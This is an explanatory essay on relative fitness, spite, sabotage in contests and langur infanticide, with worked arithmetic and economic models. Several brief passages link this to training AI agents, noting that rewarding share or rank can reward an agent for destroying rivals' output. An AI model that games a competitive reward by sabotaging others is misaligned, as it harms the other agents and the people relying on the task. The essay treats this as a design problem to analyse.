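# Why counting offspring rewards destroying rivals' offspring: infanticide, spite and relative fitness

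## What does it mean for reproduction to be scored against rivals?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more or less common because their carriers leave different numbers of surviving offspring. Biologists measure an individual's reproductive success, or fitness, in two ways. *Absolute fitness* is the number of its offspring that survive to adulthood. *Relative fitness* is that number compared with the population average. Relative fitness determines which traits become more common, and an animal can increase it either by raising more young or by causing others to raise fewer.

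Male langurs (monkeys of South Asia) and male lions sometimes kill infants that other males fathered. These killings are among the best-known cases in which biologists have asked whether harming a rival's young brings an evolutionary benefit, and why. The infant's death may free something the killer can use, such as the mother's time. It may remove a competitor, which helps anyone whose success is measured against the victim's or who competes with it for a fixed number of places. Or it may benefit the killer's relatives. People who train AI systems face a version of the same problem when they reward one agent for finishing ahead of another.

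### More offspring and a smaller share

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, the paper that founded the modern theory of social behaviour, held that any definition of fitness should rest on the number of adult offspring. A population geneticist who wants to know what happens next divides that number by the average. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, give the standard rule for organisms that reproduce without sex:

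new share of a type = old share × (fitness of the type ÷ average fitness of the population)

Suppose a population has 100 such animals, 50 of type A and 50 of type B. In ordinary years every adult leaves one surviving offspring, so the number of each type stays the same. Then the food supply improves, and each A leaves 1.2 surviving offspring on average while each B leaves 1.8.

| Generation | Type A | Type B | A's share |
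|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| 2 | 72 | 162 | 31% |

The As are reproducing more than they ever did, but they are on course to become a rare type in the population. Their absolute fitness has risen from 1 to 1.2, while their relative fitness in the first good year has fallen from 1 to 0.8, which is 1.2 divided by the new average of 1.5.

Growth like this cannot last. Smith and colleagues note that all biological populations are density regulated, meaning that high fitness crowds the habitat and crowding then lowers fitness. Suppose the habitat holds 100 territories and an animal without one dies before it breeds. The 150 young of generation 1 now compete for 100 places. If each has the same chance, 40 As and 60 Bs get in, so the original As have left an average of 0.8 adults each and the original Bs 1.2. These match the relative figures from before because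 relative fitness is fitness divided by the population average, which the limit on territories holds at 1. Hamilton assumed much the same of nature in general, writing that the environment usually forces average fitness towards one.

A fixed number of places is enough to make reproduction competitive, because each place a B takes is one an A does not get. Removing a young B improves the chances of every remaining juvenile, so the remover may get only a very small share of the benefit.

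Models that use relative fitness usually fix the population size from outside the model, so, as Smith and colleagues point out, average fitness can fall to any level without the modelled population shrinking as a real one would. In a textbook example, some bushes in a population that bears plenty of fruit evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The neighbours weaken and die, and the new trees take the water and nutrients and spread. But a trunk takes a lot of resources to grow, and once every plant has one, they all shade each other and produce less fruit than the bushes did. The harmful type had higher relative fitness at each step, but the population's average fitness fell.

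A high count in one generation doesn't guarantee success either. Fitness is an expectation, and the outcome also depends a good deal on luck. Smith and colleagues restate an old result of the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane about a new mutation whose carriers leave on average 1 + *s* surviving offspring where everyone else leaves one. If *s* is small and family size varies randomly in the ordinary way, the mutation has only about a 2*s* chance of escaping early extinction. A mutation worth 5% more offspring therefore dies out about nine times in ten.

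### Offspring at one remove

An animal's relatives, as well as its own young, can carry copies of its genes. Hamilton started from the fact that a full sibling, like a child, has a one-half chance of carrying a copy of a given gene. An animal that helps its sister raise young can therefore spread its own genes, including any gene that disposed it to help.

Hamilton defined *inclusive fitness* to attribute each effect on reproduction to the animal that caused it. It is the number of adult offspring an individual would produce without others' help or harm, plus the individual's own effects, good and bad, on the number of offspring others produce. Each of these effects is multiplied by the individual's relatedness to the animal affected: one for a clone, one-half for a full sibling, one-quarter for a half-sibling and one-eighth for a cousin.

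The result for helping is Hamilton's rule, which Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, writes in its usual form. Selection favours a helpful act when

*RB* − *C* > 0

where *C* is the offspring the helper gives up, *B* the extra offspring the recipient gains and *R* the relatedness between them. Hamilton's illustration was that an animal obeying the rule would give its life for more than two brothers, or more than eight first cousins. Relatedness here means similarity measured against the population at large, so a recipient picked at random scores zero and help given to it earns nothing.

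Under the rule in Hamilton's model, an animal also takes from a sibling only if it can use at least half of what the sibling loses. Selection favors taking from an unrelated animal even when this destroys a great deal for a small benefit.

Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, estimated the terms of the rule for a small songbird that they and their colleagues have followed near Sheffield since 1994. Most nests fail, usually because a predator finds them, and late in the season some of the failed breeders help feed another pair's chicks. Each helper raised a male chick's chance of joining the breeding population by 6.2 percentage points, which adds 0.292 male recruits over an average brood. They counted only males because young females mostly leave the area. Helpers had an average relatedness of 0.16 to the brood, so their benefit was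 0.292 × 0.16, or 0.0467. They gained another 0.0012 because the chicks' father, whose workload they lightened, survived slightly better. Helping also cut a bird's own chance of living to the next season by an estimated 0.23, a loss of 0.0287 in the same units. The total benefit exceeds the loss by about 67%.

That margin is less secure than it looks. Helpers survived much better than the birds that declined to help, 56% against 24%. Hatchwell and colleagues attribute this to weak birds declining, and they reached the figure of 0.23 by assuming that weak birds were equally common among those with no relative to help. The benefit is also uncertain. At the bottom of the 95% interval, 0.11 extra recruits, the benefit falls to about 0.019 and helping would bring no net advantage.

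*Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* raises a more basic objection to field studies of this kind. They generally take an existing behaviour, estimate the three terms and check the inequality. This does not test the rule, because whether it holds depends on how one defines costs and benefits. The tit study is therefore best read as a worked example of the calculation, with plausible values. Artificial evolution offers a cleaner test. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, a study of evolving robots, the 1964 rule accurately predicted the results even though the robots' genetics broke several of its assumptions.

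### Four kinds of social behaviour

A social act changes the fitness of the animal that performs it (the actor) and of at least one other (the recipient). Each can gain or lose, and *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) names the four combinations as follows.

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

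The words describe effects on offspring and imply nothing about feelings. A tree that shades out its neighbour is selfish in this sense.

West and colleagues count gains and losses over a whole lifetime, so a fight that sets an animal back at first but later wins it a territory can count as selfish. They also count absolute numbers of offspring, which matters a good deal for classifying harmful acts. An animal that gives up one offspring to destroy three of a neighbour's gains two relative to the neighbour, but it still has one fewer than it would have had, so the act is spite. Anyone who scored the same act by the difference between the two animals' offspring would call it selfish, and would then wonder why it is so much rarer than ordinary selfishness.

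In 1964, Hamilton did not expect to find behaviour that harms both the actor and the recipient, and his diagram labels it "counter-selected". He called it spite only in 1970, by which time he had seen that selection could favour it if the victims were less similar to the actor than the population average, which makes *R* negative.

### What the animal wants

Animals do not need to know about this accounting. An animal's nervous system rewards it for things close at hand, such as food, warmth, sex or contact with its young, rather than for its number of descendants. Selection has kept the nervous systems whose rewards happened to lead to surviving offspring.

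One could go further and argue that selection favours particular traits rather than fitness itself. Suppose a moth breeder likes pale moths, and lets every pale one mate but only half of the dark ones. Pale moths then have twice the fitness of dark moths, but it would be odd to say the breeder is optimising for fitness. The breeder is selecting for paleness, and the difference in fitness measures how strongly. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting by eating whichever moths stand out against the bark. The favoured trait can also reverse, as it did for England's peppered moths, which became mostly dark in sooty cities and pale again once the air cleared. On this view, selection favours a changing series of traits, so we should expect animals to want what those traits involved, such as the survival of their own young, and to have no interest in fitness itself.

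The best reply is that the single target and the changing series describe the same process. A species that lives through cold and warm periods is selected first for long fur and then for short fur, but throughout it is also selected for the rule "long fur if cold, otherwise short", and some animals do follow such a rule. One could in principle write out fitness as an enormous rule of this kind, and selection would favour it in every environment. It does not evolve because so much machinery would be too great a burden to carry. This seems right as a description, but it does not close the gap between what selection favours and what animals are motivated to do. The gap is clear in humans, since a man could father hundreds of children through sperm banks at very little expense, and hardly anyone tries.

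Lack of brainpower may be enough to explain why evolution has not produced a dragonfly that pursues the count of its descendants directly. It is a less persuasive explanation for a pigeon with some 300 million neurons or a chimpanzee with 28 billion, which could presumably run some rough general-purpose calculation if that were worth doing. A more interesting hypothesis is that it would not be worth doing. An animal cannot observe its future descendants, and the present cues it has to rely on are poor. Learning from results would take far too long, since the result of choosing a mate arrives seasons or years after the choice. A single master estimate of fitness would also be fragile, because a mutation or an unusual environment could throw off everything that depended on it. Other animals could manipulate the estimate, and the animal itself could find ways to produce the internal signal of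 success without the success. A collection of narrower drives, for food, mates, safety and young, is less exposed to these problems. The hypothesis fits what animals are like, but it remains untested in that form because nobody has a fitness-maximising animal to compare.

A male who gains offspring by killing an infant therefore need not want a rival to fail, or have any concept of a rival's offspring, because his gain depends only on the consequences of the killing.

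A designer of artificial agents can reward each agent directly for its count of offspring, which evolution has not done, but must choose which count to use. Suppose the As in the earlier example, with 60 young to the Bs' 90, destroy 50 of the young Bs. If the designer rewards share, the As' score rises from 40% to 60% without adding any As. Rewarding absolute numbers is safer when there is room for everyone and the Bs had nothing the As could use, because the As have 60 young either way. But if there are only 100 territories, the killing raises the number of young As that find a place from 40 to 60, so the absolute count rewards it too. Changing the formula is therefore not enough. The designer also has to know how much an agent gains by removing one of a rival's offspring, compared with adding one of its own.

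## When is a rival's loss worth as much as one's own gain?

If success means a share of the total, the answer depends on how large the competitor's share already is. Suppose an animal has *w* surviving offspring and its rivals together have *W*. Its share is

share = *w* ÷ (*w* + *W*)

Call the total *T*. One more offspring of its own raises the share by about *W*/*T*², and one fewer for its rivals raises it by about *w*/*T*². (These are the slopes of the share with respect to *w* and *W*, so they are exact only for very small changes.) The ratio between them is the exchange rate between harming and producing:

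value of one offspring lost by a rival ≈ (*w* ÷ *W*) × value of one more of one's own

If *N* competitors all have the same number of offspring, each one's rivals together have *N* − 1 times as many as it does, and a rival's loss of one offspring is worth 1/(*N* − 1) as much to it as one more offspring of its own. Two equal competitors therefore gain as much from each other's losses as from their own successes. A competitor with more than half of all the offspring gains more from a rival's loss than from a success of its own.

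| | Starting share | One more of his own | One fewer for a rival | *w*/*W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two males with 4 offspring each | 4/8 = 50% | 5/9 = 55.6% | 4/7 = 57.1% | 1 |
| Ten males with 4 offspring each | 4/40 = 10% | 5/41 = 12.2% | 4/39 = 10.3% | 1/9 |
| A male with 6 against a male with 2 | 6/8 = 75% | 7/9 = 77.8% | 6/7 = 85.7% | 3 |

For the two equal males, a rival's loss is worth slightly more than one's own gain, although the formula makes them equal. The formula assumes very small changes, and one offspring in eight is not very small. A birth enlarges the total while a death shrinks it, which gives the death a small extra advantage. This advantage disappears in a large population.

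With ten males, the loss of one rival offspring adds about a quarter of a percentage point to a male's share of all offspring, while one more of his own adds more than two points. He would have to destroy eight of his rivals' offspring to gain more than he would from one extra of his own. If effort is limited, killing is the better use of it only when destroying one offspring takes less than about a ninth of the effort of raising one.

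The value of a rival's loss relative to one's own gain also changes as the contest goes on. In the earlier example of 60 young As and 90 young Bs, removing one B is worth about two-thirds as much to the As as adding one A. After the As have destroyed 50 of the Bs, it is worth one and a half times as much. As a competitor scored by its share pulls ahead, it gains more from harming rivals relative to producing more offspring. The same is true of relative fitness, which is the share multiplied by the number of competitors, *N*. If the score is instead the difference between one's own result and the average of the others, each unit a rival loses is always worth 1/(*N* − 1) as much as a unit of one's own gain, whether one is ahead or behind.

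### Who else benefits

The fraction 1/(*N* − 1) is small in a large group because most of the benefit goes to animals that did nothing. Suppose ten parents have 20 juveniles each, and the 200 juveniles compete by lottery for 100 territories. Each juvenile has a one-in-two chance of getting a territory, so each parent expects ten of its young to get one. Now suppose one parent kills another's juvenile. The half territory that juvenile would have taken on average is now shared equally among the 199 survivors, only 20 of which are the killer's own.

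| | Places gained from the death |
|---|---|
| The killer's 20 juveniles | 0.05 |
| The victim's 19 siblings | 0.05 |
| The 160 juveniles of the eight other parents | 0.40 |

The killer gets a tenth of what it freed. If it had raised one more juvenile instead, that juvenile would also have taken about half a place, but a tenth of this would have come from its siblings, leaving the parent nine-tenths. Killing a rival's juvenile is therefore worth one-ninth as much as raising one more, which matches the formula's 1/(*N* − 1) when *N* is 10.

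In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) derived the same result for any population of constant size. Gains and losses in such a population must sum to zero, and an actor that harms others at random gains 1/*N* of the room this frees. Selection favours the harm when the actor gains more offspring from that room than it loses by the act. They classify this harm as selfish because it leaves the actor with more surviving offspring. Hamilton had instead attributed the benefit to a negative relatedness, −1/(*N* − 1), between the actor and its victims.

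Their worked example is the "super-territory", an area larger than its owner needs, which some biologists had explained as a way of spitefully shutting others out. In the model, each extra unit of territory lowers the owner's own fertility by an amount *a*, takes resources from neighbours and reduces the number of young that will compete for space in the next generation. Territory size evolves to 1/(*aN*), where *N* is the population size, so doubling the population halves the territory. With *a* at 0.05, territories evolve to 4 units in a population of 5 and to 1 unit in a population of 20. Owners make up for their lost fertility because their surviving young face less competition.

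*N* is the number of individuals competing for the same places, which can be far smaller than the population. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (Karev 2024) presents Christian Hilbe's result that, even in an infinite population, competition within random groups of size *N* has the same effect as scoring each individual by (1 − 1/*N*) times its own payoff minus 1/*N* times its opponent's. A rival's loss is therefore again worth 1/(*N* − 1) as much as an equal gain of one's own.

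Economists reached a similar conclusion about contests, in which people spend money or effort they cannot recover in the hope of winning a prize. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon, and in that model nobody invests in it once there are enough contestants. Amegashie (2013) explains in *Sabotage in Contests* that contestants keep all of the benefit of improving their own performance but share the benefit of weakening a particular rival with everyone else in the field.

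In the territory example, each competitor has a reason to leave the harm to someone else. Suppose that killing a juvenile carries a risk of injury that loses the killer 0.1 of a place on average. With ten parents, the killer would gain only 0.05 from the death, so no parent does it, even though the killer and the eight bystanders would together gain 0.45. With two parents and 20 territories, the killer would gain about 0.26, which outweighs the risk. A coalition that pools its interests counts as a single competitor, so if five of the ten parents acted together, they would value a loss by the other five as highly as a gain of their own.

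This dilution applies only to acts that harm one rival at a time. An act that deprives every rival of one offspring reduces *W* by *N* − 1. If all competitors have equal numbers of offspring, this benefits the actor about as much as one extra offspring would, however many competitors there are. A large population therefore gives good protection against targeted killing, but much less against acts that harm all rivals at once, such as fouling their water.

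### When only the order counts

When rewards depend on rank, the value of harming a rival depends on which rival is harmed. Suppose five salespeople have made 50, 48, 40, 30 and 10 sales, and whoever finishes first wins £1,000. The person with 48 can win by destroying three of the leader's sales or by making three more, so each sale the leader loses is worth as much to them as one they gain. This would be equally true in a field of five hundred. Destroying the last person's sales would gain them nothing. The person with 40 would also gain nothing by destroying three of the leader's sales, because the person with 48 would then win.

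The same thing happens when a fixed number of places go to the best performers. If the strongest 100 of 150 juveniles get territories, the death of any one of those 100 gives a place to the juvenile ranked 101st, regardless of who did the killing. The other survivors gain nothing, whereas in a lottery all the survivors would share the benefit.

Real contestants seldom know what the final order will be, so the value of harming a rival is the prize multiplied by the change in one's chance of winning it. This value is largest for rivals likely to finish near the cutoff for winning. Amegashie describes two theoretical studies in which the most able contestant suffers the most sabotage because they are the biggest threat to everyone else, and some laboratory contests show a similar pattern. Able people may therefore stay out, leaving the contest to weaker ones.

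Sabotage can also target the weakest competitors rather than the strongest. In a model of contests between teams, which Amegashie also describes, each team sabotages only the other side's weakest members. The model assumes that each member's contribution has diminishing returns and that teammates' contributions reinforce each other, so a given amount of damage hurts the team's result most when it falls on the weakest. In both kinds of contest, saboteurs choose the targets whose losses most affect the result.

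### When the victim had something worth taking

All of these gains come from comparison, through either a score or a fixed number of places. Suppose instead that an infant's death makes its mother available to mate, so the killer fathers one more offspring than he otherwise would. His count rises from 4 to 5, and his rival's falls from 4 to 3.

| | Before | Killing that frees nothing | Killing that also yields one offspring |
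|---|---|---|---|
| Killer's own count | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Killer's share, two males | 50% | 57.1% | 62.5% |
| Killer's share, ten males | 10% | 10.3% | 12.5% |

When a male kills a rival's offspring, his share of all offspring rises partly because the rival has fewer and partly because the freed resource lets him have more of his own. The rival's loss accounts for more than half of this rise when there are two males, but about a tenth when there are ten, because the bystanders' shares rise too. The gain from the freed resource does not shrink in a larger population, because the extra offspring are all the killer's.

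A killing that frees the mother's time still benefits the killer when success is measured by the absolute number of offspring rather than by share. Where there is room for every juvenile, a killing that frees nothing has no benefit by that measure.

Killing a rival for territory can benefit the killer alone or all the remaining competitors. An animal that kills its neighbour and takes over the territory keeps the whole gain. Killing a juvenile instead removes one future competitor for territories, which benefits everyone still competing. The difference depends on whether the killer has better access than others to whatever the victim held or would have held.

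This gives a rough test for cases in the wild. Among 500 equal males that all compete with one another, a killing that frees no resource for the killer is worth 1/499, or about 0.2%, of an additional offspring. Even a slight risk of injury would outweigh that. If males in a large population regularly take risks to kill unrelated infants, the loss to the victim's father is a poor explanation, and a freed resource is a much better one.

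### When everyone plays for the lead

The calculation changes again if every competitor acts on it. Biologists usually study such situations using John Maynard Smith's concept of an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a way of behaving that, once everyone has adopted it, cannot be displaced by a few individuals who behave differently. The standard version assumes an infinite population, in which one such individual (a "mutant") has no noticeable effect on how well everyone else does on average.

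Schaffer's *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (1988) removed that assumption. In a population of *n*, a single mutant meets *n* − 1 ordinary individuals, but each ordinary individual meets *n* − 2 others like itself and the mutant. The mutant can spread if its payoff is higher than theirs, and any harm it does to them lowers theirs. It can therefore reduce its own payoff and still spread, provided it reduces everyone else's by more. Schaffer called this behaviour "spiteful" and showed that it becomes stronger as the population gets smaller. By Patel and colleagues' accounting, it would be selfish harm wherever payoffs determine who gets a fixed number of places, because the mutant ends up with more surviving offspring.

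A simpler way to find these strategies is to look at relative payoffs. Leininger (2019) explains in *Is it really Overdissipation?* that individuals following a stable strategy behave as if each were trying to maximise its own payoff minus the average payoff of the others. These differences add up to zero across the players, so even a contest in which everyone could have done well becomes zero-sum. For two players, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011) state in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that a strategy is stable in Schaffer's sense if and only if two players who care only about the difference between their payoffs would both settle on it.

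Such a strategy does not always exist. Duersch and colleagues show that none exists when the contest for the lead works like rock-paper-scissors, where every choice loses to some other choice.

A small market shows how much playing for the lead can cost. Two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. If they produce *Q* units between them, the price is 12 − *Q*. A firm that wants the highest profit, and expects its rival to make *y* units, chooses its own output *x* to maximise

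*x*(12 − *x* − *y*)

The best choice is half of 12 − *y*. If both firms do this, each makes 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could earn more if it alone changed its output.

Now suppose each firm wants the largest lead over the other. Firm 1 maximises its own profit minus its rival's, which is

(*x* − *y*)(12 − *x* − *y*) = (12*x* − *x*²) − (12*y* − *y*²)

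The part of the formula that firm 1 controls is 12*x* − *x*², which is highest at *x* = 6 whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore make 6, the price falls to zero and they earn nothing.

| Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns | Firm 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
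| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 | −9 |

If two firms each make 4 units and one raises its output to 6, its profit falls by 4 and its rival's falls by 8. The rival can close the gap only by also making 6, which reduces both firms' profits to zero. Either firm could then earn 9 by cutting back to 3, but its rival would earn 18, so a firm that cares about its lead rather than its profit would keep making 6.

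Each firm harms its rival without sabotage, simply by making more of its product, which lowers the price. A reward for being ahead can therefore change behaviour even where rules against sabotage work perfectly. In this market the change benefits customers, who get 12 units for free instead of 8 units at a price of 4.

Lead-seekers drive the price in this market to zero however many of them there are, because an extra unit of output lowers the price for every rival at once, so the harm is not diluted as their number grows. But ordinary profit-seekers also produce more in total as their number grows. Ten of them would make about 10.9 units between them, at a price of about 1.09, so playing for the lead costs ten firms much less than it costs two.

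Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used this reasoning against Milton Friedman's conjecture that profit maximisation is a good summary of what a firm needs to survive. A firm with market power can give up some profit and hurt its profit-maximising competitors more than itself, which reduces its own chance of survival but reduces theirs by more.

### Getting there by imitation

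Firms can reach the same outcome without wanting to be ahead. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, studied firms that copy whichever firm earned the most in the previous round and occasionally choose an output at random by mistake. As mistakes become rarer, the market spends almost all of its time at the competitive outcome, where the price equals the cost of making one more unit, which is zero in the example.

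Suppose both firms make 4, and one of them makes 6 by mistake. It earns 12, which is less than before, but its rival earns only 8. The rival copies the more successful firm, so both now make 6, which is the competitive outcome. If one of them later slips back to 4, it earns 8 while the other earns 12, so it copies the other and returns to 6. Leaving the competitive outcome therefore takes more mistakes than reaching it. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended the result to a wider class of games, including some in which people overuse a shared resource or compete for a prize.

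Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that the result fails if the firms' costs differ even slightly, because the market then spends some of its time at every outcome in which all firms make the same choice. But when they tested this in experiments, the competitive outcome still predicted the results well, so small cost differences seem to matter less for behaviour than for the proof, at least in markets like theirs.

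### Paying more than the prize is worth

The customers' windfall is specific to markets. In a contest for a prize, the effort may help nobody. In Gordon Tullock's standard model, *n* contestants compete for a prize worth *V*. Each spends some amount *x*, and a contestant's chance of winning is their own *x*ʳ divided by the sum of everyone's *x*ʳ. If *r* is 1, this works like a raffle in which each pound buys one ticket. A higher *r* gives the bigger spender a larger advantage.

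Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, applied Schaffer's concept to this model. Contestants who maximise their own expected winnings each spend (*n* − 1)*rV*/*n*². Under the stable strategy, each spends *rV*/*n*, so total spending is *rV* whatever the number of contestants.

| | Total spending, own winnings | Total spending, stable strategy |
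|---|---|---|
| Two contestants, *r* = 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Ten contestants, *r* = 1 | 90 | 100 |
| Two contestants, *r* = 1.5 | 75 | 150 |

In the last row, each contestant spends 75 for an even chance of winning 100, so it loses 25 on average. Neither can improve its position relative to the other by spending less.

An extreme case is a contest in which everyone pays what they bid and the highest bidder always wins. Leininger shows that with two contestants and a prize of 100, the stable strategy is to bid at random between 0 and 200, so the two bids total 200 on average. Contestants who cared only about their own gain would never bid above 100. A bid of 150 makes sense only to someone who values keeping 100 from the rival as much as gaining 100.

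Leininger now doubts that this is overspending, arguing that in nature a prize has to come out of a common stock, so the losers in effect pay for it. With two contestants and a prize of 100, the difference between winning and losing is then 200. Average total spending never exceeds that, although the total in a single contest can. With *n* contestants and a prize of *V*, the difference is *V* × *n*/(*n* − 1), so the excess over *V* shrinks as contestants are added. This explains well why the contestants bid as they do, but it is a less convincing reason to stop calling the result wasteful. If the prize comes from outside, two contestants who spend 150 to win 100 are 50 poorer between them, however large the stakes seemed to each.

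### Whom does a competitor have to beat?

In these examples, the rivals a competitor can hurt are also the only ones it has to beat. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, separated the two groups by dividing *N* firms into markets of *n* firms each. A firm affects prices only in its own market, but its success depends on how it compares with the average of all other firms. The weight on its direct rivals is then (*n* − 1)/(*N* − 1).

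Adding a second pair of firms to the example, in a separate but identical market, reduces that weight from 1 to one-third. Ireland's condition then gives an output of 4.5 per firm instead of 6, and each firm earns 13.5 instead of nothing. With five such markets, each firm earns about 15.3, close to the 16 that ordinary profit-seekers earn. A firm can hurt only the rival in its own market, which does little to lower the average when most firms are in other markets.

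Ireland also points out a weakness in using the average as the test. Suppose a mutant firm produces so aggressively that it loses 1 and its direct rival loses 10, while two firms in another market earn 2 each. The other three firms lose 2 on average, so the mutant has beaten the average and by Schaffer's rule its strategy should spread. But the two firms earning 2 have little reason to copy a firm that is going bankrupt. Whether the strategy spreads therefore depends on whether success means beating the average or being the firm that others copy.

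## Why would a male langur kill an infant it did not father?

A male langur that attacks an infant risks injury, because other members of the group often fight back. In a large population, a rival's loss of an infant benefits him too little on its own to outweigh that risk, so evolution would favor the attack only if he also gained something else.

Hanuman langurs are leaf-eating monkeys that usually live in troops of several females, their young and one adult male. Of the 238 troops tabulated in *Population density, social pathology, and behavioral ecology* (Moore, 1999), 172 had exactly one adult male. Many of the remaining males live in all-male bands, which sometimes invade a troop and drive out the resident male. The Japanese primatologist Yukimaru Sugiyama recorded such takeovers near Dharwar, India, in the early 1960s while studying how troops come to have only one male. *The Reproductive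 Consequences of Infanticide in Langurs* (Chapman and Hausfater, 1979) describes the typical sequence. One of the invaders expels the others, stalks the females carrying unweaned infants, and soon bites the infants to death. The mothers come back into heat within days.

Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, then a graduate student at Harvard, went to India in 1971 expecting to find that infanticide among langurs was a disorder caused by crowding. She recalled in an interview with Sridhar (2018), *Revisiting Hrdy 1974*, that a professor had said male langurs killed infants where the monkeys lived at very high densities. This reminded her of John Calhoun's experiments, in which crowded rats neglected and killed their young. She dropped the crowding explanation after one short stay at Mount Abu, in Rajasthan. Males that were probably the infants' fathers tolerated them, and the attackers were males from outside.

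Hrdy proposed in 1974 that a new male gains by killing an infant because its mother then becomes fertile much sooner. Nursing suppresses ovulation, so a female with a young infant may not conceive again for a year or more, and the male has a limited time before another replaces him. Killing the infant would let him "use his short reign over a troop more efficiently" (Hrdy, quoted in Daly and Perry's 2022 *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors' Progeny by Replacement Mates*). Biologists call this the sexual selection hypothesis, after Darwin's term for selection through competition for mates.

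It makes three predictions, which Borries (1997) sets out in *Infanticide in seasonally breeding multimale groups of Hanuman langurs (Presbytis entellus)*:

- The killer is not related to the infant.
- The mother has her next infant sooner than she would have if the victim had lived.
- The killer has access to the mother afterwards, and so a better chance of fathering that next infant.

A male doesn't have to recognise his own offspring to avoid killing them. Hrdy suspected that a male tolerates an infant if he has mated with the female carrying it. That would explain why males did not attack infants "kidnapped" from another troop as long as a familiar female held them.

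The early evidence was thin. According to Time's *Animals That Kill Their Young*, Hrdy watched the langurs around Mount Abu for 1,500 hours between 1971 and 1975 and recorded 39 infants disappearing around the time of takeovers. She and her local informants saw only a few fatal attacks. Hrdy told Sridhar that her 1974 paper had not distinguished carefully enough between infants that disappeared and those confirmed dead. Before mailing reprints, she corrected a column heading by hand to read "Infants killed or missing".

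### When killing pays

Killing an infant brings forward the mother's next conception, but the male gains nothing if his own offspring then die in the next takeover. Chapman and Hausfater built a model to work out when infanticide benefits him. It counts the offspring he fathers with one female that survive his replacement by another male. The main variables are his tenure (how long he holds the troop), the interval between the female's conceptions, how far through that interval she is when he arrives, and whether his successor also kills infants.

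In the simplest case, 22 months pass between conceptions: seven of pregnancy, 13 of nursing without ovulation, and two monthly cycles before the female conceives again. An infanticidal successor kills all unweaned infants but spares those already weaned or not yet born.

Suppose a male takes over one month after a female gives birth. If he kills her infant, she conceives his first offspring in month 2 of his tenure, gives birth in month 9, weans in month 22 and conceives his second in month 24. If he spares it, she nurses it for another 12 months, which delays each of these events by a year. She conceives his first offspring in month 14 and his second in month 36.

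His surviving offspring with this female are then as follows.

| Tenure | Kills, successor spares | Spares, successor spares | Kills, successor kills | Spares, successor kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 months | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 28 months | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 months | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If a male holds the troop for 28 months and his successor kills infants, a male who killed the first infant keeps two offspring, because one is weaned and the other unborn when he loses the troop. A male who spared that infant has only a seven-month-old, which the successor kills. If the tenure is 18 months, the male who killed does worse, because his only offspring is nine months old and dies, while the other male's is still in the womb and survives.

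The younger the infant, the more time the male saves by killing it. Killing a newborn saves 13 months of nursing, while killing a 12-month-old saves one. If the female is pregnant or already cycling when the male arrives, there is no unweaned infant to kill, and infanticidal and non-infanticidal males do equally well.

Chapman and Hausfater then averaged over all these possibilities, assuming that takeovers happen at random points in the female's cycle and that she has a one-in-three chance of conceiving in each month of cycling. When killers are rare, killing gives a male more surviving offspring at every length of tenure they considered, up to 80 months, so the behaviour should spread. Once most males kill, killing reduces a male's number of surviving offspring if his tenure lasts 8 to 19 months, 32 to 40, 54 to 61 or 77 to 80. These losses are small, and the gains at tenures near 26, 47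 and 69 months are large, so killing can persist. But killers who succeed one another generally have fewer surviving offspring than males in a population where nobody kills.

Field data gave average tenures of about 46 and 27 months at Dharwar and 28 to 31 months at Mount Abu, all near the model's peaks, though Chapman and Hausfater rightly call the comparison a very limited test. The average is a poor guide because a population in which half the males lasted 14 months and half lasted 40 would also average 27 months, yet every one of those males would do worse by killing infants.

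The model is more useful for showing what kind of gain the male makes. It counts only his own surviving offspring, and his predecessor's loss adds nothing to that count, so his whole advantage comes from the time the mother would otherwise have spent raising the infant.

### Crowding, accidents and missing witnesses

Many anthropologists did not accept that killing infants could be normal behaviour. Curtin and Dolhinow argued in 1978 that it was an aberration, found only in a few langur populations living under abnormal conditions. They had a reasonable point about its distribution, since observers saw killings regularly at some sites and never at others. If killing is a good strategy, the difference between sites needs explaining.

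Moore thought both sides were wrong to expect that infanticide would rise steadily with density if crowding mattered at all. He thought the data suggested that density affects how many males live in a troop. When a troop has only one male, he is usually replaced abruptly, and the newcomer finds many infants he did not father. Crowding could therefore influence infanticide even if it does not make the animals ill.

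Moore also re-examined Calhoun's rats and found their behaviour less disordered than its reputation. Calhoun had kept six populations of about 80 rats, each in a row of four connected pens. Where males were relatively scarce, few slept in the most desirable end pen, apparently because dominant males could keep the others out. Where there were more males, the dominant ones settled for the other end pen, which was worse but still defensible. Where there were more still, no male could monopolise any pen. Animals that defend a resource only when it is worth the effort would be expected to behave this way, but Moore had only six populations to compare and did not analyse the infant killing itself.

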